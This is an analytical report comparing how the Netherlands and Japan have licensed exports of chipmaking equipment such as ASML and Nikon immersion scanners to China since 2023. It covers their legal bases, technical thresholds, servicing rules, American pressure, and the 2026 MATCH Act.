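# Dutch and Japanese export controls on chipmaking equipment for China: a comparison

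## The equipment, the 2023 understanding and the two licensing systems

In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands began to require government licences for exports of the machines that turn silicon wafers into advanced computer chips. These machines are known as chipmaking equipment or, in American documents, semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME). Japan's rule took effect in July 2023 and covers 23 kinds of equipment from about ten makers. The Dutch rule followed on 1 September and mainly affects one company, ASML. Neither rule names China, but both governments acted under pressure from the United States, which was concerned about Chinese chipmakers. It is hard to say which of the two allies has since been stricter, partly because they sell different machines and license them under different laws.

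### How chips are made and who sells the machines

A chip begins as a small patch on a wafer, a thin polished disc of silicon. The plant cleans the wafer, because a speck of dust can ruin a circuit. Deposition then adds a thin film of insulating or conducting material. Annealing heats the wafer to repair the crystal and settle added atoms into place. In lithography, a machine projects light through a patterned plate, the photomask, onto a light-sensitive coating to print the outline of the circuit. Etching removes the material that the coating leaves exposed, and inspection machines measure the result and look for defects. The plant repeats these steps dozens of times, in varying order.

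Making a single chip takes more than a hundred different pieces of equipment, according to the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigated the industry for eleven months. Five companies hold an estimated 80 to 85% of the market: ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Smaller specialists also matter, because a plant that lacks one kind of machine cannot finish a wafer.

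| Step | Main Dutch and Japanese sellers | Main American sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Screen, Tokyo Electron | Lam |
| Deposition | ASM International, Tokyo Electron | Applied Materials, Lam |
| Annealing | Tokyo Electron, Screen | Applied Materials |
| Lithography | ASML, Nikon, Canon | none |
| Etching | Tokyo Electron | Lam, Applied Materials |
| Inspection | Lasertec (mainly photomasks) | KLA, Applied Materials |

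ASML and ASM International are Dutch, and the other firms in the middle column are Japanese. ASML has about 83% of the lithography market. Nikon and Canon sell mostly to plants that make older types of chips.

Lithography machines can print finer patterns when they use light of a shorter wavelength. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only ASML sells them, and none has gone to China, because the Dutch government has withheld the licences since 2018 or 2019. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print through a film of water, are the next most advanced. ASML and Nikon both make them, and they are the most advanced lithography machines that China has been able to buy. Dry DUV machines and older types are less advanced. China had no commercially viable DUV machine of its own when the House Select Committee on the CCP reported in 2025, although a prototype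 was reportedly in testing at SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips.

The table's one empty cell explains much of what Washington later asked for. If the Netherlands stops ASML from selling a machine, no American firm can supply a replacement, and Nikon is the only other possible source of an immersion machine. Tokyo Electron, by contrast, competes directly with Applied Materials, Lam and KLA, so if the United States bans a sale and Japan does not, the order can go to a Japanese firm. The United States therefore needed the Dutch to withhold machines that American firms did not make, and needed Japan mainly to stop its firms from replacing the American equipment being withheld.

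### The American rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, set a separate threshold for each type of chip. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the thresholds as 16 or 14 nanometres for logic chips, which do the computing; 18 nanometres for DRAM, a computer's short-term memory; and 128 layers for NAND, its long-term storage.

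Part of the US controls was list-based, meaning that exporters needed a licence for goods whose technical features matched an entry on a list. Washington listed 11 types of equipment used only for advanced chips, and selling them to anyone in China required a licence. Less specialised machines were subject to an end-use control, which depended on what the plant produced. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a paper by Gregory Allen and Emily Benson from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains that SMIC's 14-nanometre plants faced refusal for both kinds of machine, while its 28-nanometre plants could still buy everything except the advanced types.

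An end-user control depends on who the buyer is. The United States uses the Entity List, a register of companies and institutions to which exporters need a licence to sell. The October rules also barred American citizens and companies from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, even where the equipment was foreign. This restriction covers servicing, meaning maintenance, repair, spare parts and software updates for machines already in the plant.

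How a government treats licence applications matters as much as what it lists. The Bureau adopted a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned plants, meaning officials refuse an application unless the applicant shows good reason to approve it. CSIS regards this as a ban in practice. The Bureau reviewed applications for foreign-owned plants in China case by case, and South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers soon received one-year authorisations.

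Washington had one tool that could reach beyond its own exporters. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to foreign goods made with, or containing, US technology. In October 2022 it covered certain advanced chips and left out the machines that make them, as Swanson (2023), in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology*, reported for the New York Times. For Dutch and Japanese equipment the White House relied on persuasion. (It widened the rule to equipment in December 2024, with an exemption for both countries.)

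The main argument for involving allies was that their firms could help China replace American machines much sooner. Allen and Benson judged that China would need decades to do this by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. They also thought the controls could create new competitors for American toolmakers. Developing a rival to an American etching or deposition tool costs billions of dollars, which had deterred Dutch and Japanese firms, but a Chinese market closed to Americans might make the expense worthwhile. The new products could then compete with American ones everywhere else. An American official told Reuters at the time that the unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

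Emily Benson told Swanson that the Dutch and the Japanese similarly feared that foreign competitors would take their place if they left China, and that losing that market could erode their technical lead.

### The understanding of January 2023

American, Dutch and Japanese officials met in Washington on 27 January 2023 and agreed to restrict some exports, but they did not announce the agreement. Madhani (2023), reporting for the Associated Press, cited one person who spoke anonymously because the deal was not yet public. Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister, told reporters in The Hague that day that the subject was so sensitive that "we only communicate in a very limited way" (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, attributes the silence to fear of Chinese retaliation. For similar reasons,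 the Netherlands and Japan each chose to draft their own measures rather than copy the American ones.

Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because details remained open. The known contents come from unnamed sources and inference. Sources confirmed to CSIS that the three governments had agreed to restrict advanced lithography and to stop Dutch and Japanese firms from filling the gaps that American sellers left. BNN Bloomberg reported that the Dutch would keep at least some immersion machines from China and that Japan would put similar limits on Nikon.

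The terms also had gaps that American officials could see early on. In February 2023 Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce, told a Senate committee that the allies would not restrict their own citizens' support for advanced Chinese plants, adopt an equivalent of the Entity List, or control items specifically for China's production of its own chipmaking equipment. Wolf concluded that Japanese and Dutch companies could still sell China goods and services that their American competitors could not.

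Because the 2023 understanding has no published text, outsiders cannot check whether the Netherlands or Japan did what it promised. If a machine is missing from the Dutch or Japanese list, that government may have negotiated its exclusion, or it may have later failed to restrict a machine it had agreed to cover.

### Two legal bases

Both countries' controls normally follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree by consensus on a common list of weapons and dual-use goods, meaning goods with civilian and military uses. The list covered EUV lithography machines but not immersion DUV machines. One test applied to machines whose light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, and immersion DUV machines use exactly 193. A second test was based on the smallest feature a machine can print, but only EUV machines met it under the list's formula. Russia is a member and could block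 any change, so both governments had to use national powers.

Japan already had a suitable law, the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025), a presentation by the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), explains that the Act provides the framework, cabinet orders list the kinds of goods controlled, and ministerial orders set the technical details. To add chipmaking equipment, the government only had to amend a ministerial order, which required no new vote in parliament. Only METI can issue export licences under the Act. METI says about 120 people at its headquarters and 50 in local branches work on security export control. Headquarters examines the sensitive applications, and twelve branches handle the rest.

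The Netherlands bases its controls on Article 9 of the European Union's dual-use regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021). The EU keeps a common list of dual-use goods, but Article 9 allows a member state to ban exports of goods outside that list, or require licenses for them, "for reasons of public security" or for human rights reasons. The state must notify the European Commission and the other members and give its precise reasons. Allen and Benson had expected the Dutch to use Article 4, which concerns goods that may serve nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them. Article 9 was a better fit because it allows a standing list of machines without a finding about what each one is for.

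By May 2026, 19 of the 27 member states had adopted measures under this power, according to a notice on *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). Germany uses it for some etching machines, among other things. Article 10 also lets one member state require licences for goods on another's list, but only after its authorities have told the exporter that the goods may serve a use of concern. In a letter to the Dutch lower house of 8 March 2023, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, doubted that many states would do so quickly, because few of them have such equipment to export and nobody had tried the clause before. The letter is part of the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023) papers on arms export policy.

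The resulting order, the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), forbids exports of the listed equipment from the Netherlands without the minister's licence. Only shipments out of the EU count as exports. Exporters apply to the Central Office for Import and Export (CDIU), part of Dutch Customs, and must name the recipient, the end user and the final destination. The ministry expected 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year after that.

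Because the form names the end user, a Dutch official can refuse a listed machine to one Chinese plant and allow it to another. But the Dutch have no power to restrict unlisted machines based on the buyer alone. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a later paper by Allen and Isaac Goldston, EU members have no end-user controls in their export law and must use sanctions to single out a company. Japan has an end-user list, to which it added 42 organisations from China and elsewhere in January 2025, but the list is for entities linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Allen and Goldston found no ally that had publicly placed end-user controls on Chinese chip companies. The House Select Committee on the CCP, however, reported that the Netherlands and Japan both limit sales of specified ASML and Tokyo Electron tools by end user. Both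 accounts can be true if those limits came later or were never published.

Neither ally has announced a presumption of denial. The Government of the Netherlands promised case-by-case assessment in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) and added that "this is not an export ban". Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japanese officials would not apply the presumption either. However, Allen and Benson pointed out that the Dutch could adopt a presumption of denial without publishing the change.

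### Two senses of holding the line

People who ask whether an ally has "held the line" can mean two things. One is strictness toward China, or how much the ally's controls keep from Chinese chipmakers, which depends partly on which machines need a licence, how often officials refuse one, and whether servicing continues. The other is independence from Washington, or how far the ally makes its own decisions about controls despite American demands.

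An ally can be strict without being independent, and vice versa. A government that adopted every American proposal within weeks would be very strict but hardly independent. One that refused every request and kept selling would be independent but lax. A government can also be both strict and independent, since it may conclude for its own reasons that China should not have a certain machine, perhaps even before Washington does.

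It is hard to tell whether the Dutch cabinet acted independently, because governments seldom admit to giving way. In her letter of March 2023, Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, presented the coming controls as the cabinet's own conclusion about national and international security. She wrote that they were meant to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons, avoid long-term strategic dependence, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The letter does not name the United States and mentions only talks with "international partners", although it was written less than six weeks after the Washington meeting. It therefore does not show whether the cabinet made its own decision or yielded and preferred not to say so.

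## What the texts of the rules require

The Dutch and Japanese rules define the machines they control by measurements such as wavelength, temperature and alignment error, so exporters can work out for themselves whether a machine needs a licence. The texts are good evidence of what each government chose to control, but much weaker evidence of how officials handle licence applications.

### The lists of 2023

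Japan's ordinance, METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令* (2023), added 23 categories of equipment to the ten that already needed a licence. Of these additions, the IEA's policy database entry *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* lists three for cleaning, eleven for deposition, one for annealing, four for lithography, three for etching and one for inspection.

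Most of the entries describe something that plants need only for recent chips. One covers etching tools that remove silicon germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon, which plants use to carve out the thin silicon sheets inside the newest transistors. Another covers dry etching tools that cut straight down, but only if they have a pulsed high-frequency power supply, a gas valve that switches in under 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled temperature zones. The inspection entry covers machines that check photomasks for EUV lithography.

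The Dutch order published in the Staatscourant in June 2023 had six equipment entries. They covered lithography machines, EUV pellicles (thin films that keep dust off a photomask), machines for making pellicles, and three kinds of deposition tool. All six have a counterpart among Japan's 23 entries, often with the same numerical limits. For example, both lists cover tools that grow silicon layers at 685°C or below and have a separate chamber for cleaning the wafer first.

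The length of the lists is a poor measure of how strict the controls are, because each government mainly listed equipment that its own companies sell. The Netherlands has no large maker of etching machines, so a Dutch entry for etching would have kept little equipment from China. Lithography is a fairer comparison because the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Nikon both make immersion scanners, which print patterns on a wafer section by section.

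### Which immersion scanners need a licence

Both governments use the same formula for the finest pattern a scanner can print. It multiplies the wavelength of the light by a constant and divides the result by the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus:

smallest feature = constant × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

A lithography machine needs an export licence if its resolution is 45 nanometres or less. The resolution is calculated by multiplying the wavelength of the machine's light by a constant and dividing by its numerical aperture. Immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres, and the better ones have a numerical aperture of 1.35. The older entry based on the Wassenaar Arrangement sets the constant at 0.35, which gives 50 nanometres and leaves these machines out. The Dutch and Japanese lists of 2023 set it at 0.25, which gives about 36 nanometres,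 so the same machines are covered.

The new constant still leaves out dry machines. A lens working in air cannot have a numerical aperture above 1, so a dry machine using 193-nanometre light scores at least 48, which is too high to meet the test. An immersion machine meets it once its numerical aperture reaches about 1.07.

The Dutch order added a second condition, based on overlay, which is how far off a machine is when it lines up a new pattern with one it has already printed. Overlay matters because plants can make features finer than a scanner's limit by printing one layer in several passes, and misaligned passes ruin the chip. In 2023 the Dutch required a licence only for scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. That covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later models but not the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

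Japan's 2023 entry had no overlay condition. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls, had asked METI to add one during the public consultation. CISTEC's *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見（その２）* (2023) argued that an overlay limit would make a later international agreement easier. METI therefore left the condition out deliberately, or at least knowing that it had been proposed.

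Press reports that Japan covered "all" immersion machines were close to correct in 2023, leaving aside any with an unusually small aperture, but they no longer are. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024), a set of slides on that year's amendments, shows that from 8 September 2024 Japan's entry covers only scanners with an overlay of 2.4 nanometres or less. METI said the thresholds were revised because a level playing field with other countries' controls was needed.

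The Netherlands moved to the same limit as Japan by widening its controls. The *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), an amendment published in the Staatscourant, extended controls to scanners with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, including the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. It took effect on 7 September 2024, one day before the Japanese change. The ministry expected nine extra applications at first and five a year after that.

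Japan's written rules on scanners were stricter than the Dutch ones for about a year, and the two have matched since. Neither now covers an immersion scanner with an overlay above 2.4 nanometres.

### The additions of 2025

The next Dutch amendment, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), took effect on 1 April 2025. It added two kinds of cleaning tool, seven kinds of deposition tool, and machines that measure wafers or inspect them for defects. It also covered software that adjusts photomask patterns for DUV lithography, and equipment that raises the output of a listed scanner by at least 1%.

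The inspection entry applies to tools designed to find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller. Plants making the most advanced chips look for defects below 10 nanometres, according to ASML figures reported in the trade magazine Bits&Chips (van Gerven, 2025, *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list*). The entry therefore also covers tools much less capable than those plants need.

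Japan's additions followed on 28 May 2025. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025) lists ten new entries for equipment that processes or measures wafers. Several match the Dutch ones closely, including the 21-nanometre defect limit. Others have no Dutch counterpart. These include tools that heat a wafer above 1,000°C for less than two milliseconds and tools that etch the vertical channels that connect stacked chips.

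METI also tightened existing entries. The dry etching tool described above now needs a licence if its valve switches in under 500 milliseconds and its wafer holder has ten or more zones, so having 19 zones no longer exempts it. A few changes loosened the controls. For one kind of carbon film, the thickness at which a deposition tool needs a licence rose from 100 nanometres to two micrometres, and METI labelled the revision partly a relaxation.

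| Process step | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Three entries in 2023, one more in 2025 | Two entries in 2025 |
| Deposition | Eleven entries in 2023, more tools in 2025 | Three entries in 2023, seven more in 2025 |
| Annealing | One entry in 2023, one more in 2025 | None |
| Lithography | Immersion scanners and three EUV-related entries in 2023; upgrades and nanoimprint in 2025 | Newer scanners and EUV pellicles in 2023; older scanners in 2024; output upgrades in 2025 |
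| Etching | Three entries in 2023, more tools in 2025 | None |
| Inspection and measurement | EUV photomasks in 2023; wafer defects and overlay in 2025 | Wafer defects and overlay in 2025 |

Japan's rule on scanner upgrades has become broader. METI's slides of May 2025 described a licence requirement only for equipment that both brought an immersion scanner within the resolution and overlay limits and raised a listed scanner's output by at least 1%. The text in CISTEC's *リソグラフィ装置（貨物等省令第６条第十七号ヘ、ヲ、エ、テ）* (April 2026) requires a licence for equipment that does either. The Dutch upgrade entry mentions only output.

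Canon makes no immersion scanners, and its dry machines fall outside the formula. It sells nanoimprint tools, which press a patterned stamp into a soft coating instead of projecting light. Japan already controlled such tools if they could make lines 45 nanometres wide or narrower. In May 2025 it created a separate entry for those with an overlay of 4.0 nanometres or less. At the same time it made bulk licences easier to obtain for the tools that remained under the older entry, as METI's *外国為替令及び輸出貿易管理令等（重要・新興品目等）の改正の概要について* (2025) records. Canon's more precise nanoimprint tools therefore did not benefit from that change.

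### What moved to the EU list

Since 15 November 2025 the EU's common list has included most of what the Dutch had listed on their own in 2023. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) lists five entries that moved to the EU list: scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, EUV pellicles, and the three original kinds of deposition tool. Exporters in every member state now need a licence to ship these items out of the EU.

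The later Dutch additions remain national controls. They include the NXT:1980i class of scanner, output upgrades, inspection and measuring machines, cleaning tools and the seven newer deposition entries. The Dutch government could drop these by amending its own order, but it can no longer decide alone to lift controls on the NXT:2000i.

### Destinations and types of licence

Both lists apply to friendly countries as well as to China, but Japan offers different types of licence for different destinations. Jiji Press's *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reported that 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, would have a simplified procedure, while exports to China would need individual permits.

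*Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a law firm summary by Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang (2023), describes which licences are available for which destinations. An exporter to one of the favoured destinations can obtain a general bulk licence, or a special general one if it has a compliance programme, and then ship repeatedly without applying again. Neither licence is available for the group that includes China. Exporters to China need an individual licence for each export or, contrary to what Jiji's wording suggests, a specific bulk licence for continuing sales to the same customer. North Korea is in a further group for which no bulk licence is available.

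The Dutch order, which has no such grouping, requires a licence for every destination outside the EU, so exports to a Taiwanese or South Korean plant need a licence just as exports to a Chinese one do. The application form from the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, offers two types of licence, one of them individual. Companies can also use the form to submit a trial application for a sale they are still considering.

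The closest European equivalent to Japan's simplified procedure is the EU general authorisation EU001. It lets exporters send most goods on the common list to a few close partners, including the United States and Japan, without applying each time. It does not cover South Korea or Taiwan, or goods that only the Netherlands lists. For the older scanners, the Dutch text therefore places a heavier burden on sales to allies than the Japanese one does, though this does not make it stricter toward China.

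The minister can attach conditions to a Dutch licence and can withdraw it later for reasons of foreign or security policy. When the ministry adds equipment to the list, however, licences it has already granted remain valid until they expire.

### An older scanner under both systems

Suppose a Chinese chipmaker wants to buy an ASML NXT:1980i in October 2023. The machine uses 193-nanometre light and has a numerical aperture of 1.35, which gives a resolution of about 36 nanometres and meets the Dutch list's resolution criterion. But its overlay is above 1.50 nanometres, so the list does not cover it, and ASML needs no Dutch licence, whichever Chinese company is buying.

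The plant then asks Nikon for a scanner with the same aperture and overlay. The resolution is again about 36 nanometres, and because Japan sets no overlay limit at this point, Nikon must apply to METI. Nikon could ship to a South Korean buyer under a bulk licence, but for a Chinese plant it needs an individual licence or a specific bulk licence for that customer.

By December 2026, both sales require a licence. ASML applies under the Dutch national list because the EU list covers only scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. Nikon applies under the same Japanese entry as before, which still covers its scanner because the overlay is below 2.4 nanometres. If both scanners had an overlay of 2.5 nanometres, Nikon would have needed a licence in 2023 but not in December 2026, and ASML would not have needed one at either date.

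The example shows only when a company must apply for an export licence. Either government could have approved every application, or refused every one, under the same list.

### How far the rules reach servicing

Neither list has an entry for servicing, but the rules cover it indirectly by controlling things that engineers need for the work. The Dutch list covers specially designed parts and accessories for the listed machines, software specially designed for their "use", and technology necessary for that use. EU law defines use to include installation, maintenance, repair and overhaul. A replacement part designed for a listed ASML scanner, a software update and a confidential repair manual can therefore each require a licence to leave the EU.

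Adding a machine to the control list extends these controls to its maintenance. The Dutch technology magazine Computable noted that before September 2024, companies could export and maintain the less advanced DUV machines without a licence. Once the NXT:1980i was listed, its special parts, software and repair technology also needed licences, even for scanners that Chinese plants had bought years earlier, when no licence was needed.

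The Japanese ordinance also covers parts, accessories and programs designed for using the listed machines, but it controls less know-how than the Dutch rules. For using a machine, it controls only programs. It controls other technical information if that information is needed to design or manufacture a machine. As the rules are written, a repair procedure that is not a program can be exported more easily from Japan than from the Netherlands.

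In 2024, METI began to require licences for technology for making gate-all-around transistors, the newest design for advanced chips. It made a similar allowance, exempting technology used to qualify or maintain the plant's tools.

Both countries leave much servicing unrestricted. Machines that are not on the list can receive parts, updates and repairs. So can listed machines if the work needs only ordinary components and no controlled software or technology. A Dutch or Japanese engineer already in China may do that work even at a plant making advanced chips, whereas an American would need permission from the US government. CSIS found that the allies it surveyed restrict services only when the services relate to weapons of mass destruction, and do not count advanced chip production as such a case.

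Companies can also move production abroad. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan has an equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule, so their controls may not cover a part made in a third country. CSIS gives a precedent from 2019, when Japan required individual licences for certain chemicals going to South Korea and Japanese companies responded by making them at subsidiaries there.

### What remains of Wolf's three gaps

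Both governments have lengthened their lists considerably since Kevin Wolf's testimony of February 2023, but most of what Wolf found missing is still missing.

The clearest case is support by citizens, which no later Dutch or Japanese amendment to the lists restricts.

Unlike the Entity List, neither equipment list restricts sales based on the buyer's name. The House Select Committee on the CCP reported that both governments limit sales of certain tools by end user. If so, the limits probably work through licensing decisions or unpublished instructions. Outsiders cannot check such limits against the texts of the rules.

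Japan widened its end-use checks in October 2025. Exporters of certain sensitive goods outside the main list must now consider whether a buyer may use them for conventional weapons. This check could stop a sale to a military supplier, but a plant does not fail it merely because it makes advanced commercial chips.

The remaining gap concerns China's own toolmakers. American rules restrict goods going to companies that develop chipmaking equipment in China, even if the goods are not on any list. The Dutch and Japanese lists partly cover this. A Chinese toolmaker cannot get special parts for a listed scanner, or the technology to build one, without a licence, but it can buy ordinary lenses, valves or pumps for a machine of its own design unless another entry covers them.

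The rules also leave the outcome of an application open. Neither list sets conditions that an application from a Chinese chipmaker must meet, or conditions under which officials must refuse it.

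## What the two governments decided under American pressure

Evidence about how the two governments used their lists and responded to further American demands comes from company announcements, ministers' remarks and many reports citing anonymous sources. More of it covers the Netherlands than Japan, so the lack of a known Japanese decision is weak evidence that Japan made none.

| Date | Netherlands | Japan |
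|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Announces controls on 8 March | Announces controls on 31 March |
| Summer 2023 | Rule takes effect on 1 September | Rule takes effect on 23 July |
| End of 2023 | Partly revokes an ASML licence | No revocation known |
| September 2024 | Adds older immersion scanners | Adds an overlay limit for scanners |
| Spring 2025 | Extends its list on 1 April | Extends its list on 28 May |
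| Late 2026 | Openly opposes the MATCH Act | No public position known |

### Licences granted and withdrawn in 2023

Schreinemacher's letter to the Dutch parliament of 8 March 2023 did not include a list of machines. On 31 March, Japan published a draft rule covering 23 kinds of equipment, and the industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said it was not aimed at any particular country. Japan's rule took effect almost six weeks before the Dutch one.

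After the Dutch controls took effect, the government licensed ASML to keep shipping the listed scanners to China until the end of 2023. This gave Chinese plants several more months to buy them, and during that time the government approved most of the sales that the controls covered.

The Dutch government did stop some shipments. On 1 January 2024, ASML disclosed in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the government had recently revoked part of a licence for two of its newer immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. The company said this affected "a small number of customers in China" and would not have a material impact on its 2023 results. The licence covered only shipments in 2023, so the revocation stopped the last deliveries of a trade that was about to end anyway.

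The revocation affected some Chinese customers but not others. Selective revocations like this are one way the Dutch could apply the end-user limits that the House Select Committee on the CCP described.

It is less clear who made this decision. Bloomberg reported at the time that American officials had asked ASML to cancel some of the shipments before the year ended. If that is right, the best-documented Dutch refusal shows that the Netherlands was strict toward China, but not that it acted very independently of Washington.

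No similar Japanese revocation is known. That may only mean that no Japanese company announced one.

### The dispute over servicing in 2024

Chinese plants could keep running the restricted machines they already had, because ASML and Tokyo Electron, unlike American firms, could still service them. A Bloomberg report carried by Fortune, *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* (Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki, 2024), described servicing as a central part of Washington's effort to align its allies with the original American controls. In a second set of talks, the United States was asking the Dutch and Japanese governments to match new measures it was preparing on memory chips, additional tools and specific Chinese companies.

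According to Bloomberg's anonymous sources, Washington backed these requests with a threat to use the foreign direct product rule to halt the servicing itself if the Netherlands and Japan did not stop it "voluntarily". Van Gerven (2024) relayed that report on 29 August in *ASML faces more restrictions in China*, and wrote that the Dutch government was reportedly expected to let ASML's licences to maintain its best immersion machines in China, and to supply parts for them, expire at the end of the year.

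The government's next public step came on 7 September 2024, when it added the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, along with their special parts and software, to the Dutch control list. This made the Dutch rules formally stricter and moved some decisions from Washington to The Hague. Since the autumn of 2023 the United States had required its own licences for shipments of these scanners to certain advanced Chinese plants, and Reuters described the Dutch measure as retaking control from the Americans.

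It is unclear whether the servicing licences lapsed at the end of 2024. A complete halt is unlikely, because ASML was still maintaining machines in China in 2026. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) listed maintenance contracts among the company's important sources of income there. The government may have refused licences for particular machines or plants, or renewed them with conditions.

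Japan faced the same American request and a more explicit Chinese warning. Senior Chinese officials repeatedly told their Japanese counterparts that China would retaliate severely if Japan further restricted the sale or servicing of chipmaking equipment, according to people who spoke to Leonard and colleagues. Toyota privately told Japanese officials that it feared losing access to minerals needed to make cars. China had temporarily suspended rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, after a clash in disputed waters, and restricted exports of gallium, germanium and graphite in 2023.

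American officials took the threat seriously enough to work with Japan on securing other supplies of minerals. They expected an agreement by the end of 2024. One senior official said Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's resignation should not affect the talks because the policy had support across the Japanese government.

Japan added equipment to its list in May 2025 despite China's warning. It is not known to have decided either to restrict servicing or to refuse the American request. Japan could have limited servicing through individual licences without announcing it, but it controls less repair know-how than the Netherlands does, so it would have had fewer applications to refuse. In 2026, American lawmakers were still trying to restrict Tokyo Electron's servicing, which suggests they did not think Japan had restricted it enough.

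### The exemption of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 the US Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. Foreign companies now needed an American licence to send certain machines to China, or to particular Chinese plants. The department exempted exports from a group of countries that included the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

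Under the exemption, the Dutch and Japanese governments would continue to decide on exports by ASML and Tokyo Electron from their home countries. The companies still had to comply with Dutch and Japanese controls, and the American restrictions on what US citizens could do at Chinese plants remained in place.

Washington probably exempted the two countries because they had national controls, which both had revised only three months earlier, and not because they had met every American demand. Neither government had publicly agreed to stop servicing, and neither had an equivalent of the Entity List. Washington may have accepted partial alignment because imposing its own rule on close allies would have damaged the cooperation it needed. Leonard and colleagues reported that the allies regarded the rule as draconian and that American officials preferred a diplomatic solution.

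The exemption is therefore imperfect evidence that the two governments were independent. They kept the power to decide partly by adopting much of what Washington wanted, and the United States could also withdraw the exemption later.

### The requests of 2025

American pressure continued under President Trump. In February 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials in his administration had met Dutch and Japanese officials to discuss stopping ASML and Tokyo Electron engineers from maintaining equipment in China. This was essentially the request the Biden administration had made the year before. In June the trade magazine Bits&Chips ran the headline "US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs".

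Both allies extended their lists that spring. The Dutch government had announced its additions in mid-January, before Donald Trump took office, so they were not a response to the February meetings. Neither country is known to have made a public commitment on servicing during the year. The Americans were still asking, a sign that two years of persuasion had not given them what they wanted.

### The MATCH Act

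In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties proposed setting a deadline for the allies. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in the House on 2 April. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, led the Senate version. Ricketts' announcement, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), refers to "closing servicing and entity-specific loopholes", two of the main differences between American and allied controls.

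The original text, the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), sets out a sequence of steps:

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, American officials identify the equipment and the Chinese plants it covers. They start negotiating with the allies immediately.
2. By day 150, they either certify to Congress that every allied supplier has adopted matching controls or name the countries that have not.
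3. If they cannot certify this, they must extend American controls to equipment from the countries they have named. They may postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps to comply.
4. If an ally later adopts the controls, they may lift the American ones for its exports. They must restore them if the ally weakens its rules.

The original bill covers all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", so both governments would have to drop the 2.4-nanometre overlay limit from their lists or find another way to stop the sales. The bill also covers some etching and deposition tools, which matters more to Japan because Tokyo Electron sells both.

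The bill would bar new machines from Chinese-owned plants anywhere in China, whatever kind of chip they make. Existing foreign-owned plants would be exempt. Stricter rules would apply to advanced plants and to facilities belonging to Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong and China's own equipment makers, among others. For these, the bill would forbid almost any item with American content or technology and require officials to refuse licences for servicing, which it defines to include remote troubleshooting, training and software updates as well as repairs.

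Either ally would find the bill hard to satisfy, even if its government agreed with all of it, because neither has published end-user controls on Chinese chip companies. The bill accepts other measures with "the same practical effect", but 150 days is a short time to create them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). For that meeting, Baumgartner offered a softer text with a longer deadline (*Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). It still required licences for servicing but no longer required officials to refuse them. However, one reporting clause required officials to review servicing applications "under the same standard", which may have been meant to restore a presumption of denial. The substitute also listed removing allies' existing exemptions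 as one way to extend American controls, so the Netherlands and Japan could lose the exemptions they had gained in December 2024.

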